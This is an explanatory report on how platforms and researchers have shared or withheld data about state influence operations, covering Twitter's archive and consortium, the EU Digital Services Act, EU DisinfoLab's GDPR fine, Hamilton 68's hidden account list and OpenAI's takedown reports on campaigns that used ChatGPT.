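In early 2022 Twitter stopped adding to the public archive and began sending new data to the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, a group of vetted researchers. It also wanted to share records of other kinds of rule-breaking, and said it had to balance openness against safety and security. This is a plausible reason for restricting access, since files on spam or abuse would include data on many more ordinary people than files on state-run accounts. Twitter said in its December 2021 announcement that the public would still get "key insights".

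The consortium's rules were much more specific than the "available on request" statements in the disinformation papers. Applicants needed a main post at a university, news organisation, non-profit or civil society group, experience with large datasets, a specific project in the public interest and a plan for keeping the data safe. Undergraduates, people who worked mainly for companies or governments, and anyone who planned to pass the data on to outsiders could not join. Twitter alone decided which applicants to admit. The rules kept the data away from most people who might misuse it, but also from security firms and unaffiliated investigators.

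Twitter opened applications to researchers in September 2022 and had accepted about 50 by October 27, when Elon Musk bought the company, former employees told Reuters. The day before the sale, it released six datasets on networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three linked by Twitter to China and three to Iran. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* reports that outside researchers found 705,864 tweets from the networks, of which 592,333 (84%) had received no likes. DiResta helped lead that analysis at the Stanford Internet Observatory and has a stake in the argument that such work was useful, but the figures support her.

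Dang (2023) reported in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who had worked on the consortium were gone by January 2023. At least a dozen datasets they had been preparing never came out. Nobody told the consortium's members that the programme had closed. Two of them said they could still use the old files but had received nothing new for at least two months, and the Stanford team no longer had anyone to contact.

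Bastos writes that access to the database ended after the change of ownership, but X's website still describes the consortium in the present tense and invites applications. The website also offers the hashed archive for 2018 to 2022 to anyone who enters an email address and accepts the company's developer terms. The public version, which Twitter had considered the lesser one, has therefore lasted longer. Published files can survive as long as somebody keeps a copy, while gated access can end when the staff who read applications, prepare files and answer questions leave.

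X still removes influence networks but tells outsiders less about them than it used to. In August 2026 it announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, including 200 that posted about American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). DiResta notes that X did not say how much engagement the 200 accounts got or what the other 199,800 were doing. Some politicians spoke as if all 200,000 had been manufacturing opposition to data centres. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed part of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience. If X had released the data, other researchers could have checked this within days, as they did in 2022.

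### Adding ordinary users for comparison

The archive contains only accounts that Twitter had removed, so researchers cannot use it alone to tell how those accounts differed from everyone else. If 40% of an operation's posts were published during office hours, a researcher needs to know the figure for ordinary users before treating that as suspicious. Seckin and colleagues built their labelled datasets to allow this comparison, adding over 13 million posts by ordinary accounts to the records of 26 campaigns.

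They found the ordinary accounts through the operators' hashtags and downloaded up to 100 of each account's posts from the matching dates. These include posts on unrelated subjects, which many earlier comparison sets left out. Those sets also tended to contain only post IDs, which researchers had to look up through Twitter's data service. Most researchers have been unable to afford this since Twitter ended free access in 2023, so the full text in the new files is especially valuable.

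The ordinary accounts are an imperfect comparison group. They covered a median of 31% of the operators' hashtags, and only 3% in one Iranian campaign. Popular hashtags also brought in other manipulators. Seckin and colleagues give the example of #crypto, which could add spammers to the data as "ordinary" users, so a detector would be penalized for correctly flagging them. The operators' records can span years, while an ordinary user's may cover a few days. A carelessly built detector could score well by distinguishing long records from short ones, which would be useless on a live platform.

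*Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023) used the archive to argue that thirteen states had interacted strategically, including Russia with Iran and Cuba with Venezuela. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, tested the claim against a baseline and rejected it. Accounts that post about the same controversy will sometimes repost each other by chance, so contact alone does not prove coordination. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, went further in USC Viterbi's *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (2025), saying the analysis demonstrated that no state was coordinating with another. That is too strong, because the archive could not reveal cooperation between accounts that Twitter never caught.

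### Five beliefs about influence operations

*Five Myths About Influence Operations* (Ferrara, 2026) used the archive to test common beliefs about state campaigns. The study covers 25,076,853 tweets from 9,071 accounts in seven campaigns, with matched ordinary users for five of them. Ferrara set out the tests in advance and found that, for these campaigns, every belief was either wrong or had less support than commonly thought.

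| Common belief | What Ferrara found |
|---|---|
| Operations are unified troll armies | Small teams worked on separate storylines |
| They win with moral and emotional language | Such language did not reliably raise engagement, and a deliberately meaningless measure predicted it as well |
| They make their own posts go viral | Their own accounts supplied 0.10% to 5.31% of the reach of their most successful posts |
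| They learn from feedback | They mostly followed scripts |
| They look just like ordinary users | They coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than matched real users |

The third result suggests that fake accounts cannot do much by promoting each other, which could reassure platforms. But Ferrara leaves open whether the outside audience was real people or other fake accounts that Twitter had missed, and researchers cannot tell from the archive. If many were fake, the operations did more of their own promotion than the table suggests.

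The last result is more useful to defenders. The language of individual accounts had drifted from the style of the 2016 trolls, but they could still be detected by their coordination, and Ferrara found the same pattern in twelve other groups of campaigns. A detector that looks for a typical troll's vocabulary will therefore go out of date sooner than one that compares accounts with each other.

*Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026), a second paper on the same tweets, examines claims about how hateful these operations are. A language model flagged 5,457 posts as hostile to some group. Only about half attacked people for their identity, such as their religion or ethnicity, while 30.4% attacked political opponents and 19.5% attacked foreign states. Studies that count all such posts as hate would overstate the amount of hate roughly twofold. This breakdown is uncertain because Ferrara's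 sorting rule agreed only moderately with a human expert. The paper counts 8,275 accounts instead of 9,071, perhaps because some accounts in the archive never posted.

Ferrara published only labels and counts in that paper, without tweet text or account names. This is stricter than the archive, which anyone can download with the full text. Withholding the text and names avoids repeating slurs and drawing attention to individual accounts, but readers cannot see which posts the rule put in each category. It also does little to keep the material from operators, who can download the archive themselves.

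Some research on the archive can be done without the text of posts or the names of accounts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, trained models on when archived Twitter accounts posted, replied and reposted. They then tested the models on IRA accounts from Reddit, without training them on any labelled Reddit examples. The models ranked a random IRA account above a random ordinary one 90% to 94% of the time. Content-based detectors scored 98% when trained and tested on the same platform, but 81% when tested on the other.

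Most of the advantage came from the hours at which the accounts were active. Another operation kept the same working hours as the IRA, so the method can flag a likely operation but not identify who runs it. The Reddit accounts date from 2015 to 2018, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a current campaign. Even so, the results suggest a compromise for platforms that are nervous about publishing posts. X could release the times and types of action for its 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, with codes in place of names and no text, and outsiders could still learn something about how the accounts operated.

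### Twitter's choice of cases

Every study of the archive depends on Twitter's judgement about which accounts belonged to a state. The company included only operations it could reliably link to a government or state-linked group, so commercial networks and campaigns with an uncertain sponsor are mostly missing. The files also leave out deleted posts, so an operator who regularly deleted theirs would look less active, and perhaps less aggressive, than they were.

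Outsiders could only partly check the attributions. DiResta explains that platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns and device details, which may show that a network operated from China without showing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. Her team compared the accounts with activity on other platforms, which supported Twitter's attribution in some cases but not in others.

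Twitter's disclosures extended beyond US adversaries. The public archive includes networks that Twitter tied to political parties in Spain and Ecuador, and the Stanford team used consortium data to write about US-linked accounts spreading pro-Western messages abroad. But nobody outside the company knows which suspected operations it left out, so counts of the archive's campaigns by country partly reflect where Twitter looked.

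### Whether operators learned from it

In the post announcing the archive, which The Washington Times (2018) quoted, Twitter executives Vijaya Gadde and Yoel Roth wrote that operators' tactics "will adapt and change" with geopolitics and technology. They did not say whether the archive itself might help operators adapt.

An operator could study the archive to see what the removed accounts had in common. The files show how accounts behaved in public but leave out most of the login and device evidence that Twitter used to catch them, so an operator who avoided every habit visible in the archive could still be found through a shared device. The posts could also be used to train a language model, but they would add little to what open-weight models can already write, particularly if most were as unpopular as those in the 2022 datasets.

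There is no good evidence that operators learned from the archive. The language drift that Ferrara found is weak evidence, because the archived activity of both the IRA and the small Bengali-language campaign among the seven ends in 2018, which left those operators almost no time to study files released that October. The drift also appears in the additional campaigns, some of which may be later, but press coverage of the 2016 trolls or a change of audience could explain it just as well. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* warns that an operator who did adjust to feedback, which language models now make feasible, would look measurably different from the ones in the archive.

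Chinese operators do not seem to have benefited from the archive, although they have had years to do so and it includes several of their networks. Graphika found in October 2026 that accounts from Spamouflage, a long-running campaign likely linked to China, were posing as American voters with tactics very similar to those of 2024. Linvill told Tang that the campaign is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans."

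Researchers mostly study operators who have been caught, so a group that read the archive carefully and changed its methods might never appear in a dataset. The absence of known cases of this therefore only modestly supports Twitter's decision to publish. The benefits to research are much easier to see, and they continued for years after the last public release.

### What European law gives researchers

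Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to share some data, which Twitter had done voluntarily. Since 2023, researchers have been able to request public data from these platforms. Since October 29, 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request non-public data, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reports. They apply through national regulators, such as Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, and their projects must concern systemic risks in the EU. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) lists electoral interference through online disinformation among the subjects they could study.

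Access has been patchy in practice. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that platforms have delayed or refused requests for public data. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), X provides free data only where the Act requires it and charges for everything else.

Data that platforms do provide can be misleading too. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) recorded every post shown to test accounts on TikTok and Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign, then looked for the same posts through the companies' official research tools. The tools' results were substantially incomplete and systematically biased, so a researcher who relied on them could miss part of an influence operation without knowing.

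Whether Article 40 covers operations that a platform has already removed is unsettled. Bastos reads the Act as requiring access to non-public databases like the consortium's. The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which explain its rules, give this reading some support. According to the text on the Norwegian site Europalov, platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues need not be complete and do not limit what researchers may request. A researcher could therefore request the records of a removed network even if X had never listed them.

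*Puppets or partners?* notes, however, that the regulation does not settle which categories of data platforms must provide. The paper proposes a mandatory minimum that would explicitly include data on how networks of accounts coordinate. Without one, each request depends on how the regulator and the company interpret the rules. Researchers also have to explain what they need and why, which is difficult when they have never seen the data and may not know that a network existed. Because X announced the 200,000 accounts, researchers can at least ask about those.

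The requirement to study risks in the EU could exclude many of the cases that Twitter once published. A team studying the accounts that posed as American voters would have to show that those accounts also created risks in the EU. That would probably be harder still for a team studying a domestic campaign in Tanzania or Uganda. Any data a team received would be for its own project, so a successful request would not restart the public archive.

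## EU DisinfoLab and Hamilton 68: publishing or hiding lists of suspect accounts

Unlike Twitter, which could check its suspects against login records and device details, outside investigators see only what accounts do in public, so their lists are more likely to include ordinary people with strong opinions. EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian non-profit that studies disinformation, published such a list with usernames in 2018, and a regulator fined the group. Hamilton 68, an American website launched in 2017, showed what about 600 accounts linked to Russian influence efforts were tweeting, but its operators never named the accounts.

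### The Benalla files

In July 2018, French Twitter users were busy discussing the Benalla affair, a scandal about an aide to President Emmanuel Macron. A small number of very active accounts amplified the debate, and EU DisinfoLab wanted to know whether they belonged to committed activists or whether disinformation was inflating the numbers. Nicolas Vanderbiest, a university researcher and one of its three volunteer founders, worked from data on 55,000 accounts. More than 3,300 of them ended up in four political groups, one of which consisted of supporters of the left-wing party La France Insoumise and a few acknowledged false positives.

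According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), the raw data went online because critics were already attacking the work. Vanderbiest had published a first article on July 23, and people on Twitter were asking for his method and sources. On August 5, at the suggestion of somebody connected with his university, he tweeted a link to two spreadsheets without asking his colleagues. Two days later EU DisinfoLab posted two more files, saying this would allow everything to be verified. The full study that the files were meant to defend came out only on August 8. It promised the raw data only to interested researchers and accredited journalists, but anyone with the links could download it.

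Some of the usernames were people's real first and last names, so anyone could have looked up a colleague. The files also included profile descriptions in which users had mentioned their religion or sexual orientation, and one of EU DisinfoLab's spreadsheets labelled accounts as Russophile. The Belgian data protection authority and its French counterpart, the CNIL, received more than 240 complaints.

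### The duties EU DisinfoLab breached

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, had applied for only about ten weeks. The Belgian authority judged the study and the release of the files separately.

EU DisinfoLab did not assess the study's risks to the people in the data beforehand, though it should have, because it was sorting thousands of them by their politics. It also had no register of how it used personal data and no contracts with the companies whose software collected the tweets. It stored the data insecurely with the names attached, and it did not report the leak of Vanderbiest's files, though the law requires organisations to report such leaks within 72 hours.

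The release of the files was harder to defend. Publishing personal data requires one of the legal grounds in the GDPR, and EU DisinfoLab relied on "legitimate interest". Under this ground, the aim must be legitimate, publication must be necessary to achieve it, and the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the publisher's. The authority accepted that inviting scrutiny and answering attacks were legitimate aims. But it found that EU DisinfoLab could have achieved them by replacing the usernames with codes, checking who wanted access and having them sign a confidentiality agreement. It also doubted that critics needed the raw data, because a clearer account of how the collection software worked might have satisfied them. Finally, it decided that the risk of discrimination against people with a political label outweighed EU DisinfoLab's interest.

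EU DisinfoLab replied that the tweets were already public, that Twitter's privacy policy mentioned reuse for research, and that usernames are pseudonyms people choose for themselves. The authority rejected these arguments. It found that people who tweet about a scandal would not expect to be listed in a spreadsheet of Russophiles, and that nobody had assessed how easily a reader could identify the people behind the usernames. It concluded that the release had no legal ground and also broke the rules on sensitive data, on using no more data than necessary, on informing people and on security.

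### The exemptions for journalism and research

The GDPR lets countries relax some of these duties for journalism and research. Belgium had not yet written its new exemptions, so the authority applied an older Belgian law and the EU Court of Justice's broad definition of journalism, under which anyone can be doing journalism. It overruled its own inspectors, who had argued that EU DisinfoLab did not qualify because it had not signed up to journalistic ethics rules. EU DisinfoLab did not have to warn the people concerned in advance, because the authority accepted that doing so could have compromised the study.

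The research exemption did not apply even to the study. The authority reasoned that scientists have to be more open about their methods than journalists, who may cite a software tool without revealing how it handles data. EU DisinfoLab had not even published a privacy policy.

Neither the journalism exemption nor the research exemption covered the files. A journalist has to weigh the public interest against the harm to each person in a publication, which is impossible for thousands of people in a few days. A researcher would have had to remove the profile descriptions, replace names with codes and limit access to identified people with a reason to see the data.

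Because its work counted as journalism, EU DisinfoLab could analyse 55,000 people without telling them, but it could not publish the evidence for everyone to check. The decision suggests controlled access as a solution, which helps only readers whom the publisher is willing to admit.

### Why the fines were small

The Belgian Data Protection Authority first proposed a warning and a reprimand. The CNIL objected that the number of complaints, the sensitivity of the data and the seriousness of the breaches warranted a fine. The Belgian authority then fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200, and reprimanded both. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, ranks the larger fine 40th among the 50 Belgian fines it lists.

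The authority kept the fines low mainly because they fell on a small non-profit and a private individual. It also considered that Belgian law was unclear about the exemptions at the time, that both had apologised publicly, and that online attacks may have affected their judgement. EU DisinfoLab had the data destroyed under a bailiff's supervision in September 2018 and created a paid data protection post the next month. The authority dropped the complaints about the missing register and contracts because the GDPR was new.

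It did count some things against them, including EU DisinfoLab's early answers to the inspectors. The organisation had sent undated compliance documents and later admitted that the documents had not existed at the time of the study. It said its lawyers had recommended this strategy.

The authority conceded that the fines did not fully reflect the risk to the people in the files. More than three years of proceedings and a published decision naming those fined probably hurt them more than the fines did. EU DisinfoLab had asked for anonymity to protect its reputation, but the authority refused, partly so that people in the files could point to the decision if anyone brought up their label. It noted that the data was still circulating online in January 2022, more than three years after EU DisinfoLab had destroyed its own copy.

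### How Hamilton 68 chose its accounts

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched Hamilton 68 in August 2017. The site showed which hashtags, topics and links the monitored accounts had tweeted most over the previous 48 hours and which were rising fastest.

*The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, a document from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, describes how the team chose the accounts. The team started with users who had spread disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, users who openly supported Russia, and apparent bots that boosted such accounts. Each starting point led to a network of thousands of accounts. The team then scored accounts by how much they interacted with others in the network and kept the most involved. J.M. Berger, a writer on extremism, and Jonathon Morgan, who later took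 part in the Alabama experiment, had developed most of the scoring.

The team said its list was "at least 98 percent accurate", which left up to 12 accounts that might not belong. It counted an account as correct if the account was relevant to Russian influence, and it explicitly included people who repeated Russian themes without knowing it. An American who shared RT articles every day out of conviction could count as a correct entry, so the 98% figure does not measure how many of the accounts were Russian or fake.

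### Reasons for secrecy

The team gave its fullest reasons for hiding the account names about six months after the launch, in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*. Operators who learned they were on the list would change their behaviour or open new accounts, which would be easier for them than finding them again would be for the team. Publishing names would also draw attention to individuals, when the aim was to understand the network. The team also had an ethical reason, since some of the accounts belonged to real people who might not understand their role, and it was unwilling to accuse even one person wrongly.

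The ethical reason is a good one, as the Benalla files showed that summer. The worry about operators is harder to assess, because it applies only to accounts that operators ran. If most accounts on the list belonged to sincere users, publishing it would have had little effect on the network's behaviour, and nobody outside the team could tell how many did.

### How newsrooms used it

Journalists found the dashboard convenient because it offered a new Russian angle on almost any argument. Within weeks of the launch, Fortune (2017) used it in a story about Russian Twitter bots and calls to fire the national security adviser, H.R. McMaster. In February 2018 the New York Times reported that accounts with suspected links to Russia had rushed to exploit the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Columbia Journalism Review's *Are Russian trolls behind everything?* (2018) noted that it was unclear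 how extensive or influential this activity had been.

Readers could not answer that question from the dashboard because it counted only tweets from the monitored accounts. If 600 monitored accounts each used a hashtag five times while other people used it a million times, the hashtag might top the dashboard, although those 3,000 tweets would make up about 0.3% of the total.

The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reports that a CNN commentator told viewers in 2018 that Hamilton 68 had found a dramatic increase in Russian bots siding with the Fox News host Laura Ingraham. The project's operators disputed such claims and tried to correct them. Clint Watts, a former FBI agent and co-founder of the project, had already told BuzzFeed, "I'm not convinced on this bot thing." Salon (2018) criticised continued reliance on the dashboard after that remark.

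But the site had encouraged the misreading. Racket News' *Hamilton 68* quotes the original page, which said it would help journalists identify Russian-sponsored campaigns and titled one of its two sections "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls". Few reporters on a deadline would have gone on to read the methodology, which explained that some of the accounts labelled trolls might belong to sincere Americans.

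### Twitter's private check of the list

The dashboard collected tweets through Twitter's data service, so in late 2017 Twitter's staff could work out the list from the dashboard's requests. Matt Taibbi published their emails about it in January 2023, in Racket News' *Move Over, Jayson Blair*. Twitter counted 644 accounts. 86% were English-language, and only 36 had been registered in Russia, many of them connected with RT. Twitter's reviewers thought most of the accounts belonged to "legitimate people" in the United States, Canada and Britain, and that between a fifth and a third were nearly inactive or spammy.

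Yoel Roth, then a senior member of Twitter's trust and safety staff, wrote that the accounts on Hamilton 68's list were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". He also noticed that the list over-represented supporters of Donald Trump. This made the results partly circular, because a list full of conservatives will show "Russian-linked" accounts pushing conservative topics. The operators had warned that the themes on the dashboard did not prove that Russia was targeting the right more than the left, but headlines usually omitted this warning.

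Taibbi calls Hamilton 68 a scam, but the emails show that Twitter's staff considered the list misleading, not that its makers set out to deceive. An account's country of registration is also weak evidence of who runs it, since a careful Russian operator would register from somewhere else. Still, the finding that most of the accounts belonged to real people is fairly convincing, because Twitter had internal data that the dashboard's team lacked, and Taibbi found several of these people, including a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution and a 73-year-old who spends winters in Florida.

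Roth wanted to tell Hamilton 68's operators that Twitter would release the list if they didn't. Colleagues urged caution, and the company only warned reporters off the record. Roth's plan would have exposed hundreds of ordinary users, much as EU DisinfoLab did a few months later. Twitter could instead have published the counts without names. Reporting that 36 of the 644 accounts were registered in Russia would probably have changed the coverage in 2018.

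### The operators' reply

In a fact sheet after the emails came out, the Alliance for Securing Democracy said that it had never presented the list as Russian bots, that journalists had ignored its explanations, and that it had never shared the names in a way that could harm anyone. It said that some of the supposedly ordinary people had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state accounts often retweeted. It added that the monitored accounts posted most about Ukraine, Russia and Syria on almost every day.

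The alliance also defended its work on #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about the Trump-Russia investigation. Twitter's archive later showed more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts the company had tied to foreign operations. This proves some foreign involvement, but the alliance said its own analysis at the time had found the Russian share of the activity to be "very, very small", though most of the coverage gave a different impression.

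The fact sheet undermines one of the project's earlier assurances. In 2017 the team wrote that it had manually reviewed the final list, and cited this as a reason to trust the 98% figure. In 2023 the alliance said the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts". The statements could both be true if somebody skimmed the list for obvious mistakes without examining each entry, but a skim is poor support for a claim of 98% accuracy.

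### Mistakes on open and secret lists

In 2017 a committee of the US House of Representatives published Twitter's first list of suspected Internet Research Agency accounts, with their usernames. Motherboard, a technology site, found that one of the accounts belonged to an American who had never been to Russia. Twitter at first said it was confident in its methodology. It restored the account after the story appeared, but would not tell Motherboard why, or whether it had misidentified anyone else.

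| List | Who could see the names | How problems came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's list for Congress | Everyone | A reporter found a wrongly listed American within days |
| EU DisinfoLab's files | Everyone with a link | People in the files complained within days |
| Hamilton 68's list | The operators, and later Twitter | A journalist published Twitter's emails five years later |

Mistakes on the open lists surfaced quickly because the people affected could see their own names. Publication also harmed them, since a false label can persist after it is corrected. If EU DisinfoLab had sorted its 3,300 accounts with the 98% accuracy that Hamilton 68 claimed, it would still have publicly mislabeled the politics of about 66 people.

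Keeping Hamilton 68's list secret protected the people on it from being publicly named, but it shifted false accusations to larger groups, such as everyone who had used a conservative hashtag that week. Those people could not check a list or appeal an entry.

### Practices that help with both problems

A team can hide the names and still let someone else check the list. An outside auditor, bound by a confidentiality agreement, could draw 100 accounts at random from the 644 and classify them as state-run, automated, sincere or unclear. The sample would estimate the share of sincere users to within about nine percentage points, and the team could publish the result without naming anyone. The auditor would need permission in advance to publish unwelcome results. Twitter's review was in effect a thorough audit, but its results stayed private for five years.

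Replacing names with codes, as Twitter did for smaller accounts in its archive, is useful but may not be enough when the data includes political labels. The Belgian Data Protection Authority cites a Belgian law, in force since shortly after the Benalla files, that lets researchers distribute coded data unless it is sensitive. Political opinions are sensitive, so a Belgian team with a list like EU DisinfoLab's would do better to share it only with vetted people.

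Published inclusion criteria help if readers can see what counts as a mistake. Hamilton 68's methodology was quite detailed, but a short front-page statement that the list included sincere Americans, with an estimate of how many, would have helped readers more than the description of the scoring. The team could also have named the openly Russian outlets it started from, which would have posed no risk to private people.

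It is difficult for a team with a secret list to notify account holders and correct mistakes, because telling them they are listed reveals the monitoring. The team could notify them after monitoring ends. When Hamilton 68 closed in December 2018, its team could have written privately to the account holders it believed were genuine. Some of them learned about the list from Taibbi four years later.

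EU DisinfoLab adopted several of these practices by the end of 2018, including a public privacy policy, a risk assessment and an email address for people's questions about their data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy replaced its dashboard with Hamilton 2.0, which followed only official and state-backed accounts. Anyone could see which accounts it covered, and it did not risk accusing private users on a hidden list, but it could not track covert operations. According to Wikiwand's *Alliance for Securing Democracy*, the alliance announced that it would merge into ISD-US, another research group, at the start of 2026.

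Investigators who work from public sources also have written codes. The best known is probably the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley first published in 2020, mainly for people who collect evidence of war crimes and human rights abuses. Under the protocol, investigators should gather no more personal data than they need, keep that data secure, and be accountable for their methods. By those standards, the Benalla files should have stayed offline, and Hamilton 68 should have kept a record of who checked each account. The protocol is voluntary, so it mostly constrains groups that already want to follow it.

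In Belgium, a code of ethics can now have legal consequences. The law that replaced the older journalism exemption covers only those who bind themselves to journalistic ethics rules, so EU DisinfoLab could no longer claim the exemption on the same terms as in 2018. The law's definition refers to journalism, and it is unclear whether a code written for open-source investigators would count.

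## OpenAI's takedown reports and the DISARM list of tactics

Like EU DisinfoLab and the team behind Hamilton 68, companies that remove influence operations from their own services must decide how much evidence to publish. OpenAI normally publishes a narrative with a few screenshots and withholds the account records. Its first takedown report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), committed the company to more transparency about AI-generated content. By October 2026, OpenAI had exposed 30 operations.

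### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two campaigns that used invented journalists and a research centre that looked independent.

OpenAI named the first campaign "Dark Clark". Its operators, who were in Russia, mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the reports described work done elsewhere, including on a research platform called the Social Research Center, which claimed to specialise in the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Operators posing as a woman named Mia Clark hired local researchers and paid their salaries. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another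 Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI concluded from the operators' discussions of wages, hiring and firing that they probably controlled the centre.

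The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Peruvian outlet Extra covered one such event. A Polish article about the event then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

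The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia that month, they circulated a clip in which a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

The second campaign, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists, then used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names at about a dozen outlets. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention.

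Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI did not name the outlets. This hardly protected them, because the company had identified at least one of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes OpenAI screenshots in which Instagram's own information placed his account in Iran. On the day the report came out, NPR named the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post, and Britain's Middle East Monitor, where NBC News had counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. The invented names were probably the most useful disclosure in the Iranian case, since any editor can search an archive for them.

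Naming the Social Research Center was riskier because its articles presumably carry the researchers' names, and a future employer might remember the Russian connection but not that the researchers were deceived. OpenAI reduced this risk by stating that they seemed to have worked in good faith.

### The impact scale

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to measure how far an operation spread. Ben Nimmo created the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator.

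| Category | How far the material spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into the news |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat or respond to it |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the material calls for violence |

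In its May 2024 report, OpenAI rated no operation above Category 2, as The Decoder reported, and it has rated few higher since. Dark Clark was the first it rated Category 5, because of the Polish politician's public reaction. It rated the Iranian campaign's articles Category 4 and its comments Category 2.

The scale measures where material spread, not how many people saw it or changed their minds. In an invented example, a planted article on a news site with 500 readers reaches Category 4, while a fake post seen by 5 million people on a single platform may stay in Category 2. The Iranian rating has this problem. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

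The evidence for the Category 5 rating is also weaker for the start of the chain of events than for the end. Anyone can check that the press stories appeared and that the politician responded. The claim that a forged email caused the school event comes from the operators, and OpenAI warned that they took credit for things they had not done. The claim is still plausible, because a school in Lima is unlikely to have chosen Bandera on its own, and the operators said that some schools had sent them photographs. If the claim is false, the operation may only have drawn attention to somebody else's event.

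If it is true, one could argue for Category 6, since schools acted on a forged instruction. OpenAI seems to have based its rating on how far the story spread, which is reasonable when only a handful of schools acted. The case for Category 6 would have been much clearer if Poland had introduced the entry ban.

Publishing a rating does make a takedown report less alarming. Readers who learn that an operation reached Category 1 have less reason to suspect a foreign agent behind every comment, a reaction that would itself help the operators. (A high rating might please their employer, which is one of the worries about public exposure.)

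### What operators use AI for

OpenAI described five campaigns between June and October 2026.

| Campaign | Main uses of ChatGPT | OpenAI's assessment of impact |
|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" (China, June) | Short comments, comic strips, work reports, code to automate logins | No meaningful spread |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China, June) | Short comments, cartoons, work reports | Category 1 |
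| International Burke Institute (Russia, August) | Social media posts promoting a website, channel logos | Low end of Category 3 |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia, October) | Internal reports, some forged documents and audio scripts | Category 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran, October) | Polishing articles, pitches to editors, comments | Category 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

Most of this is office work that any general chatbot can do. The Burke Institute, which claimed to be an expert community in Israel, shows how little of an operation may depend on AI. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One migration study appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The operation used ChatGPT to generate the posts that advertised the site.

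This pattern predates these five cases. In October 2025, OpenAI found that attackers of all kinds were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). Nimmo had given a reason the year before, when he told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way. The Iranian operators solved it by persuading editors. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studied suspected Chinese accounts on X, told NPR that AI was valuable to them because it made their English read authentically. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled with this a few years earlier.

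These operators would have had little use for most of what propaganda researchers produce. Published prompts or synthetic articles would not have helped the Russians hire researchers in Latin America or forge an email to a school. The login code in the data centre case was the closest thing to a research tool that any of them wanted. A released bot framework would have saved those operators some programming for mass commenting, but that activity scored lowest in these reports.

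That can support either side of the argument about release. Fake comments may be a poor way to influence people, in which case better software would change little. Or the comments may have failed because they were crude, and a framework whose accounts held real conversations would do better. The Zurich researchers' bots, which argued at length and invented life stories, at least got replies and some deltas. OpenAI's cases don't show which explanation is right, because none of the operators used such a system.

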